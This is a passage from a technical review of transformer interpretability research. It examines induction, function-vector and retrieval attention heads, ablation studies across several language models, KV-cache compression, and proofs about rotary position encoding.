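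They measured in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th. Early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, this difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). At 0.4 nats, the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early in it. Induction heads appeared in the same window. Neither change happened in the one-layer model, and the jump came earlier in two-layer models with mixed keys.

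The shared timing could have a common cause. Models might learn at that point to pass information between layers in general, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible. The ablations are stronger evidence. In small attention-only models, removing heads one at a time showed that almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with feed-forward blocks, Olsson and colleagues considered the same result only suggestive, because those blocks can combine the outputs of several heads so that their effects don't simply sum. They didn't run ablations on their full-scale models, which would have taken a lot of compute, so their evidence for large models is mostly correlational.

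Their measure also gives odd results. Once induction heads had formed, a tiny two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model both scored about 0.4 nats. The large model gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, before the measurement starts. In the small attention-only models, removing most other heads raised the score, apparently because a model gains more from copying when it has become worse at ordinary prediction.

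### Heads that carry the task

Most researchers instead use "in-context learning" to mean picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a model should answer "small". That word doesn't occur in the prompt, so literal copying can't produce it.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues looked for heads that transmit the task itself. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, such as giving antonyms. In new prompts, they shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed the task, replaced the head's output with the stored average, and measured how much this restored the correct answer. In GPT-J, an openly released model, the ten heads with the largest effect were mostly in the early-middle layers. The sum of such heads' average outputs is called a "function vector". Adding it to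 the residual stream can make a model perform the task without examples that show it.

Some of these heads attend to tokens in much the way induction heads do, so an ablation of one type can easily catch the other. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, separated them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head two scores. For the induction score, they repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens and measured how much attention the head paid to the token that induction would copy. The function-vector score follows Todd and colleagues:

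score = P(correct answer | shuffled examples, head's output replaced) − P(correct answer | shuffled examples)

They compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score, which is about 20 heads in each set for their largest models, which have 1,024. In seven of the 12 models the two sets had no head in common, and in the others they overlapped by 5–15%. But the scores are correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

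Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran each ablation twice. In the plain version, they mean-ablated the highest-scoring 1–20% of heads of one type. In the version with exclusion, they did the same but left alone any head in the top 2% of the other type. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt, and used separate tasks for scoring heads and for testing.

Without exclusion, removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy the most, followed by removing induction heads and then random heads. With exclusion, removing induction heads from models above one billion parameters did about as little harm as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop. The gap between the two types widened with model size, and in the smallest model they mattered about equally.

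The order was reversed on Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between early and late tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models. The two studies measured different abilities, so they conflict less than they seem to.

Yin and Steinhardt's result also doesn't show that induction is useless for learning from examples, because the function-vector heads they left in place have fairly high induction scores, so the model may have kept some capacity for induction. Models rely heavily on specialized induction heads when the task is to continue arbitrary sequences. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that zeroing all of these heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters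 to chance on a synthetic prediction task. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads at random had little effect.

The two types are also connected in training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt never saw function-vector heads turn into induction heads. They conjecture that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Removing induction heads during training would test this, but they left it to future work.

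Neither type of head depends on RoPE. Both occur in Pythia and Llama 2, which use it, and in GPT-2, which uses learned position vectors instead.

### Bottlenecks and strong heads

Suppose five induction heads all rely on the output of one previous-token head. Removing one induction head leaves four that can still copy, but removing the previous-token head disables all five, even though it never directly raises the probability of "Novak". A few bottlenecks like this could make some heads matter much more than others, even if every head did useful work.

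A large drop in performance after ablating a head isn't enough to identify it as a bottleneck, because removing a head that writes the answer directly would also cause one. Researchers can distinguish the two by cutting a head's connections separately. The damage should come from cutting the paths to later heads if the head is a bottleneck, and mostly from cutting the direct path to the output if it writes the answer itself.

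Another test removes a head while keeping the later heads' attention fixed. In their main ablations, Olsson and colleagues ran the intact model and recorded every attention weight, then set one head's output to zero and ran the model again with the recorded weights. Removing a previous-token head can look harmless in this test, because the induction heads still attend to the same positions as in the intact model. Zeroing the head without fixing the attention weights would reveal that the induction heads depend on it. The ablations behind the original claim about induction heads therefore hide much of the effect a bottleneck would have.

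Removing heads in combination gives a third kind of evidence. If two heads work independently, removing both should reduce performance by roughly the sum of their separate effects. If they are redundant, removing both reduces it by far more than that sum. If one head works only through the other, removing both should reduce performance little more than removing either one.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) cut the direct connection between a small model's first-layer heads and its output at successive stages of training (*What needs to go right for an induction head?*). Those heads contributed directly to the model's predictions before induction heads formed, but no longer did by the end of training. Induction in the second layer still needs information about preceding tokens, so the first layer must have been contributing through the second. This fits a bottleneck made up of a layer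 of heads rather than a single head.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, provides a test in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. Wang first calculated from the weights alone how well each component's output matches what later components read:

coupling = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

W is the matrix through which the earlier component writes to the residual stream, R is the matrix through which the later one reads from it, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The coupling is high when the directions that carry most of the output are also the ones the later component is most sensitive to. An algorithm then grouped strongly coupled heads into communities. One community of 30 heads contained the five strongest induction heads and a previous-token head (head 11 in layer 4). Of all the heads that could feed the keys of those five induction heads, this previous-token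 head had the strongest coupling to each of them, so it looks like a bottleneck on the map.

To find out whether it was one, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. The average loss was 12.61 nats on the first block and 0.21 on the copy. The difference, 12.40 nats, is the induction gain. Wang then mean-ablated different sets of heads and calculated how much of the gain disappeared:

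| Heads removed from GPT-2 small | Number | Induction gain lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five strongest induction heads | 5 | 60.8% |
| Previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% |
| Other members of the community | 24 | 13.5% |
| Previous-token head and the other members | 25 | 72.9% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% |

The model copies almost as well when only the previous-token head is removed. Removing it together with the other 24 heads in the group eliminates 72.9% of the gain, far more than the combined 15.4% from removing the head and the other 24 separately. Evidently, other heads or GPT-2's position-based route can replace the previous-token head. Removing the other 24 heads alone eliminates 13.5% of the gain, but that figure means little because removing one of the five random sets used as controls for them eliminated 36.1%.

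The 72.9% loss also occurred with all five of the strongest induction heads still in place. If the 25 heads and the five contributed independently, their losses should add up to about 95%, but they add up to 134%. The most likely reason is that the induction heads need input from the 25. They would then depend on other heads, as the bottleneck explanation assumes, but that dependence would be spread over a group, some of whose members are spare. This is an inference, because Wang didn't cut individual paths between the heads. Some of the 25 may be weaker induction heads rather than heads that supply input.

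A bottleneck could also be a direction in the residual stream that many heads share. Wang removed two such directions, chosen because they carried much more information about position than about token identity. In Pythia-6.9B, this destroyed 89.5% of the induction gain, while removing two random directions destroyed 0.2%. But it also raised the loss on ordinary text by 8.6 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about 5,400. The model needed these directions for nearly everything, so the result is little evidence about induction in particular. The damage was more selective in GPT-2 small, where removing the directions destroyed 92.3% of the gain and raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6 nats.

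### How many heads copying needs

Wang repeated the head ablations in five more models. All percentages below are shares of the induction gain lost. A value above 100% means the damaged model predicted the copy worse than it predicted the first block.

| Model | Heads in model | Five strongest induction heads | Community size | Whole community | Random heads, matched by layer | Random heads outside the community |
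| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 60.8% | 30 | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2-medium | 384 | 4.7% | 47 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2-large | 720 | 3.6% | 184 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 144 | 63.7% | 32 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 144 | 60.0% | 25 | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 41.3% | 443 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

The five strongest induction heads account for between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain. The 63.7% figure is unreliable because it comes from GPT-Neo, where removing 32 random heads from outside the community did as much damage, and Wang treats that model as a caveat rather than as evidence. The maximum in the other models is 60.8%.

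Removing the five heads had the smallest effect in GPT-2 large, where it raised the loss on the copied block from 0.24 to 0.59 nats. The typical probability of the correct token fell from 79% to 55%, which would make the model much less likely to reproduce a long string exactly, though it could clearly still copy. In GPT-2 small, removing the top five heads lowered the probability from 81% to about 0.05%.

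In Pythia-2.8B, which uses RoPE, the community contains 443 of the 1,024 heads. Wang compared it with two kinds of random set of the same size. In the layer-matched control, each random set had to take the same number of heads from each layer as the community did, to test whether damage depends only on which layers lose heads. But in 17 layers, more than half of the heads belong to the community, so there were too few heads outside it to choose from. Wang filled the gaps with community heads, which made up 222 of the 443 heads in the control.

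That control eliminated 90.5% of the gain, almost as much as removing the whole community did. This shows that the exact list of members matters little, since removing about half of them along with 221 other heads had nearly the same effect. It doesn't show that removing any 443 heads stops copying, because the control included so many community heads.

For the other control, Wang drew all 443 heads from outside the community, without matching layers. The median loss over five draws was 2.9%. This supports the distinction between members and outsiders, but the outsiders are concentrated in the layers where the community has few members, so the layers of the removed heads may explain part of the difference. The community is so large that no control can both match the layers and avoid its members.

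These results rule out the strong claim that a handful of heads can do the copying on their own. In Pythia-2.8B, removing the community except for its top induction heads destroyed 96.9% of the gain, so the five strongest heads produced almost none of it without the rest. The weaker claim that five heads contribute far out of proportion to their number still holds in three of the models. In GPT-2-medium and GPT-2-large, even that is doubtful on this measure, perhaps because other heads compensate for the missing ones.

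Some heads still matter more than others, but the important group is much larger than five. It may be smaller than 443, because Wang chose those heads by their coupling and didn't test whether copying needs each one. The second control shows that copying can do without a large part of the model, since freezing 443 heads outside the community, 43% of all the heads in Pythia-2.8B, left 97% of the induction gain intact.

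## Removing the heads that copy facts from long texts

Continuing a repeated block of text is an easy kind of copying, because each repeated token shows the model where to find the next one. Answering a question about one sentence in a long report is harder, because the question may use different words from the sentence and the model has to pick the answer out of thousands of unrelated tokens. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced this ability to a small set of heads, which they named retrieval heads. Most later work on the subject either uses their method or tries to improve on it.

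### The retrieval score

Wu and colleagues gave models needle-in-a-haystack tests and recorded where each head attended while the model wrote its answer. They counted a needle token as copied by a head if the model was writing that token and the head's largest attention weight was on the same token inside the needle. The retrieval score is the share of the needle that the head copied in this sense:

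retrieval score = needle tokens the head copied / all tokens in the needle

If each word is one token, the needle "The best snack in town is fried plantain with lime" has ten tokens. A head that attends most to each of "fried", "plantain" and "lime" as the model writes that word, but attends elsewhere for the other seven, scores 3/10, or 0.3. Only the largest weight counts, so a head that puts 30% of its attention on the right token gets no credit if another token has 31%.

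Wu and colleagues ran about 600 tests on each model, combining three needles, 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, and ten positions for the needle. They counted a head as a retrieval head if its average score over all the tests was above 0.1. In models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen 1.5 families, 3% to 6% of heads were retrieval heads, and between 45% and 73% scored exactly zero.

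The number of retrieval heads depends heavily on the threshold. Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, lowered it to 0.01 and ran the test in five languages. They counted 183 retrieval heads among the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, or 18%, and 203 among the 784 in Qwen2.5-7B, or 26%. Some of the increase comes from counting every head that passed in at least one language.

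Retrieval heads also differ in how reliably they respond. In a version of Llama-2-7B extended to 80,000 tokens, 12 heads copied at least one needle token in every test, and in Yi-6B-200K 36 heads did. The weaker heads responded only to some content. For example, if the needle was about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, a weaker head might copy the words about the sandwich but not the name of the park.

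### What models lose without retrieval heads

Wu and colleagues then masked heads, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and tested the models on new needles. With 50 heads masked, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 on the needle test. Masking 50 random heads did much less harm.

With a few retrieval heads removed, the models gave incomplete answers that mentioned the sandwich but not the park. As more were removed, the models made up answers, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge. These answers were fluent, so the models could still write. Intact models sometimes made up answers too, and when they did, their retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token, as heads do when they find nothing to copy.

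Wu and colleagues tested a more realistic task by having GPT-4 write questions about news articles. The articles were too recent to be in the training data of the model they tested, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They scored the model's answers with F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. Masking retrieval heads lowered F1 by 9.2% and 23.1% in the two cases they report, and masking random heads made no significant difference.

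Wu and colleagues also tested the same model on exam questions (MMLU), math problems (GSM8K) and questions that require combining several facts (MuSiQue). When the model wrote out its reasoning step by step, masking retrieval heads made it do much worse, because it overlooked information in the question and made up replacements. Masking made little difference when the model gave only a final answer. They think these direct answers came mainly from knowledge stored in the feed-forward blocks. That is plausible for exam questions but less so for GSM8K, since a model can't have memorized the answers to new word problems. A 7-billion-parameter model probably solves few of those problems without showing its working, so masking couldn't lower its score much.

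### Why head numbers carry over only within a family

Fine-tuning hardly changes which heads retrieve. Wu and colleagues compared the retrieval scores of all heads in a base model with those in versions fine-tuned on long texts or conversations, and found correlations above 0.8. Fine-tuning makes small adjustments to finished weights, so it can improve existing retrieval heads more easily than it can build new ones. The high correlation means that a model trained on short texts already has the heads it will later use on long ones.

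The correlation between model families was below 0.1. Wu and colleagues attribute this to differences in pretraining, but it would probably be low even for two models trained in the same way. As Trott points out in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so there is little reason to expect heads with the same number to do the same job in different models. Heads in a layer contribute independently, so swapping head 3 and head 17, along with all their weights, doesn't change the model's output. Which of them ends up as head 3 depends on the random starting weights. The low correlation rules out reusing a list of heads from one family in another, but it is not evidence that the families retrieve facts by different mechanisms.

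*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) proposes other ways to compare heads, including by what they do, when they appear in training, how deep in the model they are and how they interact with other components. Depth seems somewhat consistent across models. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025), removing heads one at a time from several models showed that the heads that mattered most for looking up values in a list were mostly in the upper layers of transformers.

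Function is harder to compare. For *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, a study listed by the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues built eight fact-extraction tasks from the annual reports that US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. For each task, they ranked heads by how strongly they responded to the question, removed the top-ranked ones, and measured the model's accuracy on all eight tasks.

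Within a model, removing the heads for one task usually damaged performance on the other tasks as well. But the damage from removing a task's heads in one model was a poor predictor of the damage from removing the same task's heads in another. It accounted for only 2% to 15% of the variation (an R-squared of 0.02 to 0.15). How fragile each task was, whichever heads were removed, was more consistent between models, with an R-squared of 0.18 to 0.59.

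The weak correlation may partly reflect the broad damage within each model. If the heads for the eight tasks overlap heavily, removing any one set does similar harm, and the remaining differences are mostly noise, which wouldn't match between models. Eight tasks are also too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The better agreement on fragile tasks suggests that some facts are harder to recover without retrieval heads, perhaps because the surrounding text offers fewer clues.

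Tasks that differ more may share fewer heads. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) found that retrieval scores were much less similar between question answering and identifying which document supports a statement than among question-answering tasks. All eight of Anand and colleagues' tasks involve extracting a fact from a filing, which makes shared heads more likely.

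### Retrieval without literal copying

Wu and colleagues' score misses heads that supply an answer without attending to the word the model writes. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2026) describes an example with a list of entries such as "scallops:50", each on its own line. One head gathers the item and its number into the residual vector of the newline that ends the entry. When the model is asked about scallops, a later head attends to that newline and extracts the number. Because this later head is attending mainly to a newline when the model writes "50", it gets no retrieval score for supplying the answer.

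Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, score heads by what they write instead. Their method, LOCOS, calculates how much a head raises the model's score for the correct answer token by reading from each position j:

contributionⱼ = αⱼ · (u · Wvⱼ)

Let αⱼ be the attention weight on position j, vⱼ the value vector there, and W the head's output matrix, so that Wvⱼ is what the head would write if it attended only to j. The model uses the vector u to turn the final residual vector into a score for the answer token. A head that gives a position only 8% of its attention can contribute a lot to that score if its output points along u, while a head that gives the position 30% contributes nothing if its output is at right angles to u.

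LOCOS adds up the contributions from the needle and subtracts the contributions from the rest of the text, scaled to the same length. The subtraction filters out heads that favour the answer token whichever part of the text they attend to, for example because the word is common.

Gema and colleagues tested the method on NoLiMa, a needle test in which the answer depends on the meaning of the relevant sentence. In their illustration, a head attends to "Eiffel Tower" and writes "Yuki", the person the sentence connects with the tower. It can do this because earlier layers may already have added information about Yuki to the residual vector at "Eiffel Tower". For the ablation, they replaced each selected head's query with its average query. The head still attends and writes, but its query no longer depends on the current token. Replacing the query disturbs later layers less than zeroing the head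 would.

They measured answers with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the longest sequence of words, in order, that the answer shares with the correct one. On 800 held-out tests, Qwen3-8B scored as follows:

| How the heads were chosen | ROUGE-L with 50 heads ablated |
| --- | --- |
| No ablation | 0.401 |
| At random | 0.358 to 0.402 (range over all numbers of heads) |
| Wu and colleagues' score, from NoLiMa tests | 0.337 |
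| Wu and colleagues' score, from literal needle tests | 0.292 |
| Attention to the needle compared with the rest | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |

Ablating 50 LOCOS heads reduced ROUGE-L to nearly zero in five of the six models and to 0.077 in Qwen3-32B.

The attention-based comparison in the table works like LOCOS but uses only attention weights, not the head's output. It closes about half the gap between the better version of Wu and colleagues' score and LOCOS, so about half of the improvement on this model comes from comparing the needle with the rest of the text. In Gemma-3-27B, the attention-based version did better than LOCOS: ablating 20 heads it selected lowered ROUGE-L to 0.118, against 0.369 for LOCOS. Gema and colleagues argue that including the head's output mainly makes the method more reliable across models, and their results support this more modest claim.

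Gema and colleagues checked whether LOCOS is circular, since it selects heads that raise the correct answer's score and then finds that removing them lowers it. They ablated heads that also raised this score strongly, but by reading text outside the needle, and performance stayed near the baseline.

They also tested stored knowledge more directly than Wu and colleagues had. With LOCOS heads ablated, the models named a city's country, answered questions about well-known people, and added or subtracted two numbers about as well as before. The heads therefore seem to be needed for using the text rather than for producing answers in general.

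LOCOS doesn't replace Wu and colleagues' older score, though. Ablating the heads it selects also reduced literal recall in five of the six models. On MuSiQue, ablating them lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08, but in the Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 models, ablating the heads selected by the older score lowered accuracy more. The two methods probably identify different parts of a larger group of heads. Even two detectors of literal copying can disagree. Bayram found that two such detectors shared only 22% of their heads in Qwen2.5 and 47% in OLMo-2.

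Translation also requires retrieval without copying. Patel and colleagues wrote the needle in one language and asked the model to answer in another. A separate language model matched the words of the answer with their counterparts in the needle, and a head's score rose each time it attended most to the counterpart of the token the model was writing. They call the high-scoring heads retrieval-transition heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, most of these were in the middle layers, while ordinary retrieval heads were concentrated near the end. For English, the two types shared only 2 of their top 15 heads but 26 of their top 50.

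Patel and colleagues then masked 25 heads at a time and gave the models MGSM, a version of GSM8K in several languages. The scores below are average accuracies over English, Chinese, German and Swahili:

| Heads masked | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60.7% | 24.7% |
| Random | 52.0% | 23.3% |
| Retrieval heads | 38.9% | 19.7% |
| Retrieval-transition heads | 6.7% | 7.7% |

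The problems and answers were in the same language, so nothing had to be translated. Even on the English problems, masking retrieval-transition heads lowered Llama's accuracy from 73.2% to 3.6%. Patel and colleagues take this as a sign that the model reasons in a form not tied to any output language and needs these heads to put the result into words.

Alternatively, the heads may be important for almost everything. Patel and colleagues looked at German exam questions that Qwen2.5-7B got right when intact but wrong under both kinds of masking. Masking retrieval heads produced incoherent text in 13% of these cases, and masking retrieval-transition heads did so in 64%. When the text was incoherent, the model had lost more than access to a fact. Testing simple stored knowledge, as Gema and colleagues did, would help decide between the two explanations.

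The masking method may have caused some of the incoherence. Patel and colleagues write that they set all of a head's attention scores to −10⁹ so that its weights would approach zero. But softmax gives equal scores equal weights, however negative they are. If the code follows the published formula, a masked head still adds noise, as a head does when it finds no match and has no sink. Masking random heads also stopped being harmless at 50 heads, where it lowered Llama's average on MGSM from 60.7% to 42.0%.

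### Training against a model without its retrieval heads

If retrieval heads enable a model to use long texts, strengthening them should improve that ability. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, tried this with a method called RetMask. For each instruction in a large set of user conversations, the intact model writes one answer, and a copy with its retrieval heads zeroed writes another. The model is then trained with direct preference optimization to make its own answer more probable relative to the copy's.

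On HELMET, a set of long-text tasks, with inputs of 128,000 tokens, the average scores were:

| Source of the rejected answers | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | 46.40 | 44.73 |
| Copy without random heads | 47.04 | 45.86 |
| Copy without random non-retrieval heads | 47.19 | 45.48 |
| Copy without retrieval heads | 48.68 | 45.62 |

RetMask raised Llama's score by 2.28 points, while masking heads that don't retrieve raised it by 0.79, so the advantage of choosing retrieval heads is about 1.5 points. Much of the improvement came from writing text with citations, where the score rose from 3.09 to 5.25, and from ranking passages by relevance, where it rose from 13.73 to 18.16. Simple recall was already at 95.13 and barely changed. In Qwen3-8B, masking random heads worked slightly better than masking retrieval heads at this length, but worse at every shorter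 length.

Ma and Okazaki attribute the difference to how concentrated retrieval is in each model. A few heads in Llama-3.1-8B have much higher retrieval scores than the rest, so a copy without them gives clearly worse answers, which makes its contrast with the full model informative. Qwen3-8B spreads retrieval over more heads, and the remaining heads make up for the missing ones. The evidence for this pattern is thin because it comes from only four models. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct also spreads retrieval widely, yet it gained 1.78 points on inputs of 8,000 tokens, close to Llama's 2.11.

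The changes inside Llama are more direct evidence that the method acts on the intended heads. Training raised the retrieval scores of the masked heads by an average of 0.051, while the scores of the others rose by 0.001.

### Keeping distant text for only some heads

While a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. For long texts, the cache can take more memory than the model itself. If only a few heads need distant tokens, the model could discard most of the cache for the other heads.

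Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, built a system on this idea. Retrieval heads keep the full cache. The rest, called streaming heads, keep only the first tokens, which serve as attention sinks, and the most recent ones. To sort the heads, the researchers gave each set of keys and values a gate α between 0 and 1:

output = α · (output with full attention) + (1 − α) · (output with first and recent tokens only)

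They hid ten random passkeys in a long text and trained only the gates, leaving the model's weights fixed. Training kept the final-layer vectors close to the intact model's while the model repeated the passkeys, and a penalty pushed the gates towards zero. Heads whose gates stayed high kept the full cache. This method measures the effect on the model's output, so it can find heads that attention weights alone would miss.

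DuoAttention kept a full cache for 25% of the heads in a long-context version of Llama-2-7B and for 50% of the key-value sets in a version of Llama-3-8B. Both models came close to full accuracy on the needle test, and Llama-3-8B handled texts of up to 1,048,000 tokens. Methods that discarded tokens for all heads failed the same test. In Llama-3-70B, a 50% cache budget lowered the MMLU score only from 79.38% to 79.35%.

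These shares are far above the 3% to 6% of heads that Wu and colleagues identified. One reason is that heads share keys and values. In Llama-3-8B, four heads share each set, and all four have to keep the full cache if one needs it. But if 5% of heads were retrieval heads scattered at random, only about 19% of the groups would contain one. Xiao and colleagues also chose the budgets to preserve accuracy on many tasks, and did not claim they were the smallest possible. Some of the additional heads may gather information for retrieval heads or use distant text in ways that the retrieval score doesn't measure.

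A streaming head still attends to nearby tokens, so zeroing it could do serious harm. DuoAttention shows only that the model can work without that head's access to the middle of a long text.

Patel and colleagues warn that such compression could cut off retrieval-transition heads, which standard detection may miss. They infer this from their masking results and did not test compressed caches. The concern is reasonable for DuoAttention because it trains its gates on copying passkeys verbatim, so a head that mattered only for translation might get a low gate value.

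Bick and colleagues went further than compressing the cache and replaced most attention heads altogether. They removed each head of Llama-3.2-1B in turn, ranked the heads by how much accuracy the model lost at looking up values in a list, and kept only the top few. Recurrent units took the place of the others. Such a unit updates a fixed-size summary as it reads instead of storing every token. The researchers then trained the new model to imitate the original:

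| Attention heads kept | Knowledge tasks, share of original score | Retrieval-heavy tasks, share of original score | Accuracy at looking up values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 101.4% | 49.2% | 13.2% |
| 5 | 100.1% | 88.3% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 101.3% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| 20 | 101.9% | 95.8% | 99.3% |
| 512 (all) | 103.0% | 98.2% | 99.4% |

Ten attention heads, 2% of the total, recovered most of the performance on retrieval-heavy tasks, while knowledge tasks did not need any attention heads. A hybrid made from Qwen2.5-1.5B gave nearly the same result. Bick and colleagues estimate that their hybrids use five to six times less memory than comparable hybrids, which keep at least a quarter of the attention heads.

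### A scarce function with few substitutes

These findings suggest that some heads matter because few other parts of the model can do what they do. This is a third explanation for the imbalance, besides idle heads and bottlenecks. For example, the model can't produce a random passphrase from the text unless a head carries it forward. But much of ordinary prediction draws on grammar, nearby words and stored knowledge together, so a model that loses one source of evidence can still use the others to narrow down the next token.

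The hybrid models are the strongest support for this explanation. Replacing every attention head with a recurrent unit left knowledge intact but destroyed most of the ability to look up a value. Restoring five heads brought back most of that ability. But the hybrids had extra training, so the retained heads may have taken over work that other heads used to share, as in pruning with retraining. Both original models also had fewer than 2 billion parameters.

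Partial masking tests the explanation in unmodified models. When Wu and colleagues masked the retrieval heads scoring above 0.4, models recalled part of the needle. This is what one would expect if each part of the needle had a few heads that could copy it. Recall should have survived until almost all the heads were gone if they were interchangeable, or ended when the first was removed if they all depended on one another.

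Masking heads harms recall less when several heads can copy the same token. Suppose a model has 50 retrieval heads and each token of the needle can be copied by any of three of them, chosen at random. Masking 25 heads at random removes all three for only 12% of the tokens, and masking 40 does so for 50%. If only one head could copy each token, the losses would be 50% and 80%. Wu and colleagues masked the strongest heads first, so their models should have lost recall sooner than in this calculation.

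Another possible cause of partial recall is that each head adds a little evidence for every token of the needle. Masking heads would then weaken the evidence for all the tokens, and the least certain ones would fail first. Wu and colleagues observed that weaker heads respond only to certain words, which suggests that different heads copy different words, but this observation comes from attention weights. A sharper test would mask only the heads that copy "sandwich" and check whether the model still recalls "Dolores Park".

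Scarcity and bottlenecks can also work together. The head that reads a number from a newline depends on an earlier head to put it there, so both are hard to replace. Partial recall rules out a single head on which all retrieval depends, but it doesn't rule out a group of supporting heads with some spare members, like the one in GPT-2 small.

Training may give this function to so few heads partly because of the training text. As Xiao and colleagues note, a model can predict most tokens from nearby words, so it seldom gains much from using distant ones. RoPE could also limit the number of these heads, because only the slow-rotating pairs of dimensions in a head can keep a match steady over thousands of tokens.

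## Proofs about what a rotary head can attend to, checked in Gemma 7B

Whether rotation makes long-range matching rare is partly a mathematical question, because a rotary head's score is a known function of distance. Barbero and colleagues proved several results about what such a head can attend to. They then examined Gemma 7B, an openly released Google model with 16 heads per layer and 256 dimensions per head, to see whether it works as the proofs suggest. They began by disputing the claim that RoPE helps because it makes attention fade with distance.

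### Does attention fade with distance?

Su and colleagues' argument that the attention score fades with distance applies to a query and a key that point the same way in every pair of dimensions. All the cosines start at 1, so the total can only fall from there. If the two vectors start misaligned, rotation can bring them into alignment, which raises the score as distance grows.

Barbero and colleagues' Proposition 3.1 makes this precise. For any non-zero query and any distance r₀, there is a key whose score peaks at exactly that distance. To build it, copy the query and turn each pair forward by r₀ωᵢ, the angle that RoPE will undo when the key is r₀ tokens back. The score at distance r is then

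Σᵢ |qᵢ|² cos((r − r₀)ωᵢ)

Every cosine is 1 at r = r₀ and below 1 at any other distance, because (r − r₀)ωᵢ can't be a nonzero multiple of 2π when ωᵢ is an algebraic number and π is not. So a head can attend more to a token 500 places back than to an identical adjacent one. The proof compares only copies of one key at different distances, so a different token with a longer key vector could still outscore them all.

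By Proposition 3.2, if the entries of the query and the key are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected score is zero at every distance. This is because rotating such a key gives another vector with the same distribution, still independent of the query. For the same reason, the whole distribution of scores is the same at every distance, so the typical size of a random score doesn't shrink as distance grows. This is a stronger argument against fading than the zero average, which could stay at zero even if the scores shrank.

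Trained heads don't use random vectors, though. Their purpose is to score matching tokens higher than others, and *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) derives a decay in this preference with distance. If the matching key is a copy of a random query plus noise, its expected lead at distance r over an unrelated key is proportional to Σᵢ cos(rωᵢ). For a head with 128 dimensions and a base of 10,000, the lead falls to 67% of its initial value at distance 10, 48% at distance 100 and 16% at distance 1,000.

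Fading is therefore real for good matches, but it looks more like a drawback than a benefit, at least for a head that has to find a distant fact. In *HoPE*, Chen, Lv and colleagues also argue that long-term decay is outdated for models that must retrieve facts from anywhere in a text. They found that models learn to favour nearby tokens only locally, while attention over the whole text is U-shaped. The percentages above assume that every pair has the same length on average. A head can keep its preference over much longer distances by putting most of its length into slow pairs.

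### Attending to the previous token

Some heads, such as the previous-token heads whose output induction heads use, need to attend to a fixed position regardless of content. According to Proposition 5.2, a head without position encoding can't do this on its own. For example, if a text is a start token followed by the same word twice, the two copies have identical vectors in the first layer and hence identical keys, so the third token's query gives them the same score. The start token also takes some of the weight, so each copy gets less than half, but a previous-token head would need to put nearly all its weight on the second position.

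The impossibility result applies only to a single head. The two copies can differ in later layers, because the third token has one more token to attend to than the second. Barbero and colleagues cite a proof by Kazemnejad and colleagues that a whole model without position encoding can in principle recover positions this way.

A rotary head can form the pattern (Theorem 5.3), and one pair of dimensions is enough to show how. Give every token the same query, an arrow of length L, and the same key, which is that arrow turned forward by ω. The score at distance r is L² cos((r − 1)ω), with its peak of L² at the previous token. The weight on that token is

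1 / (1 + Σ exp(−L²(1 − cos((r − 1)ω))))

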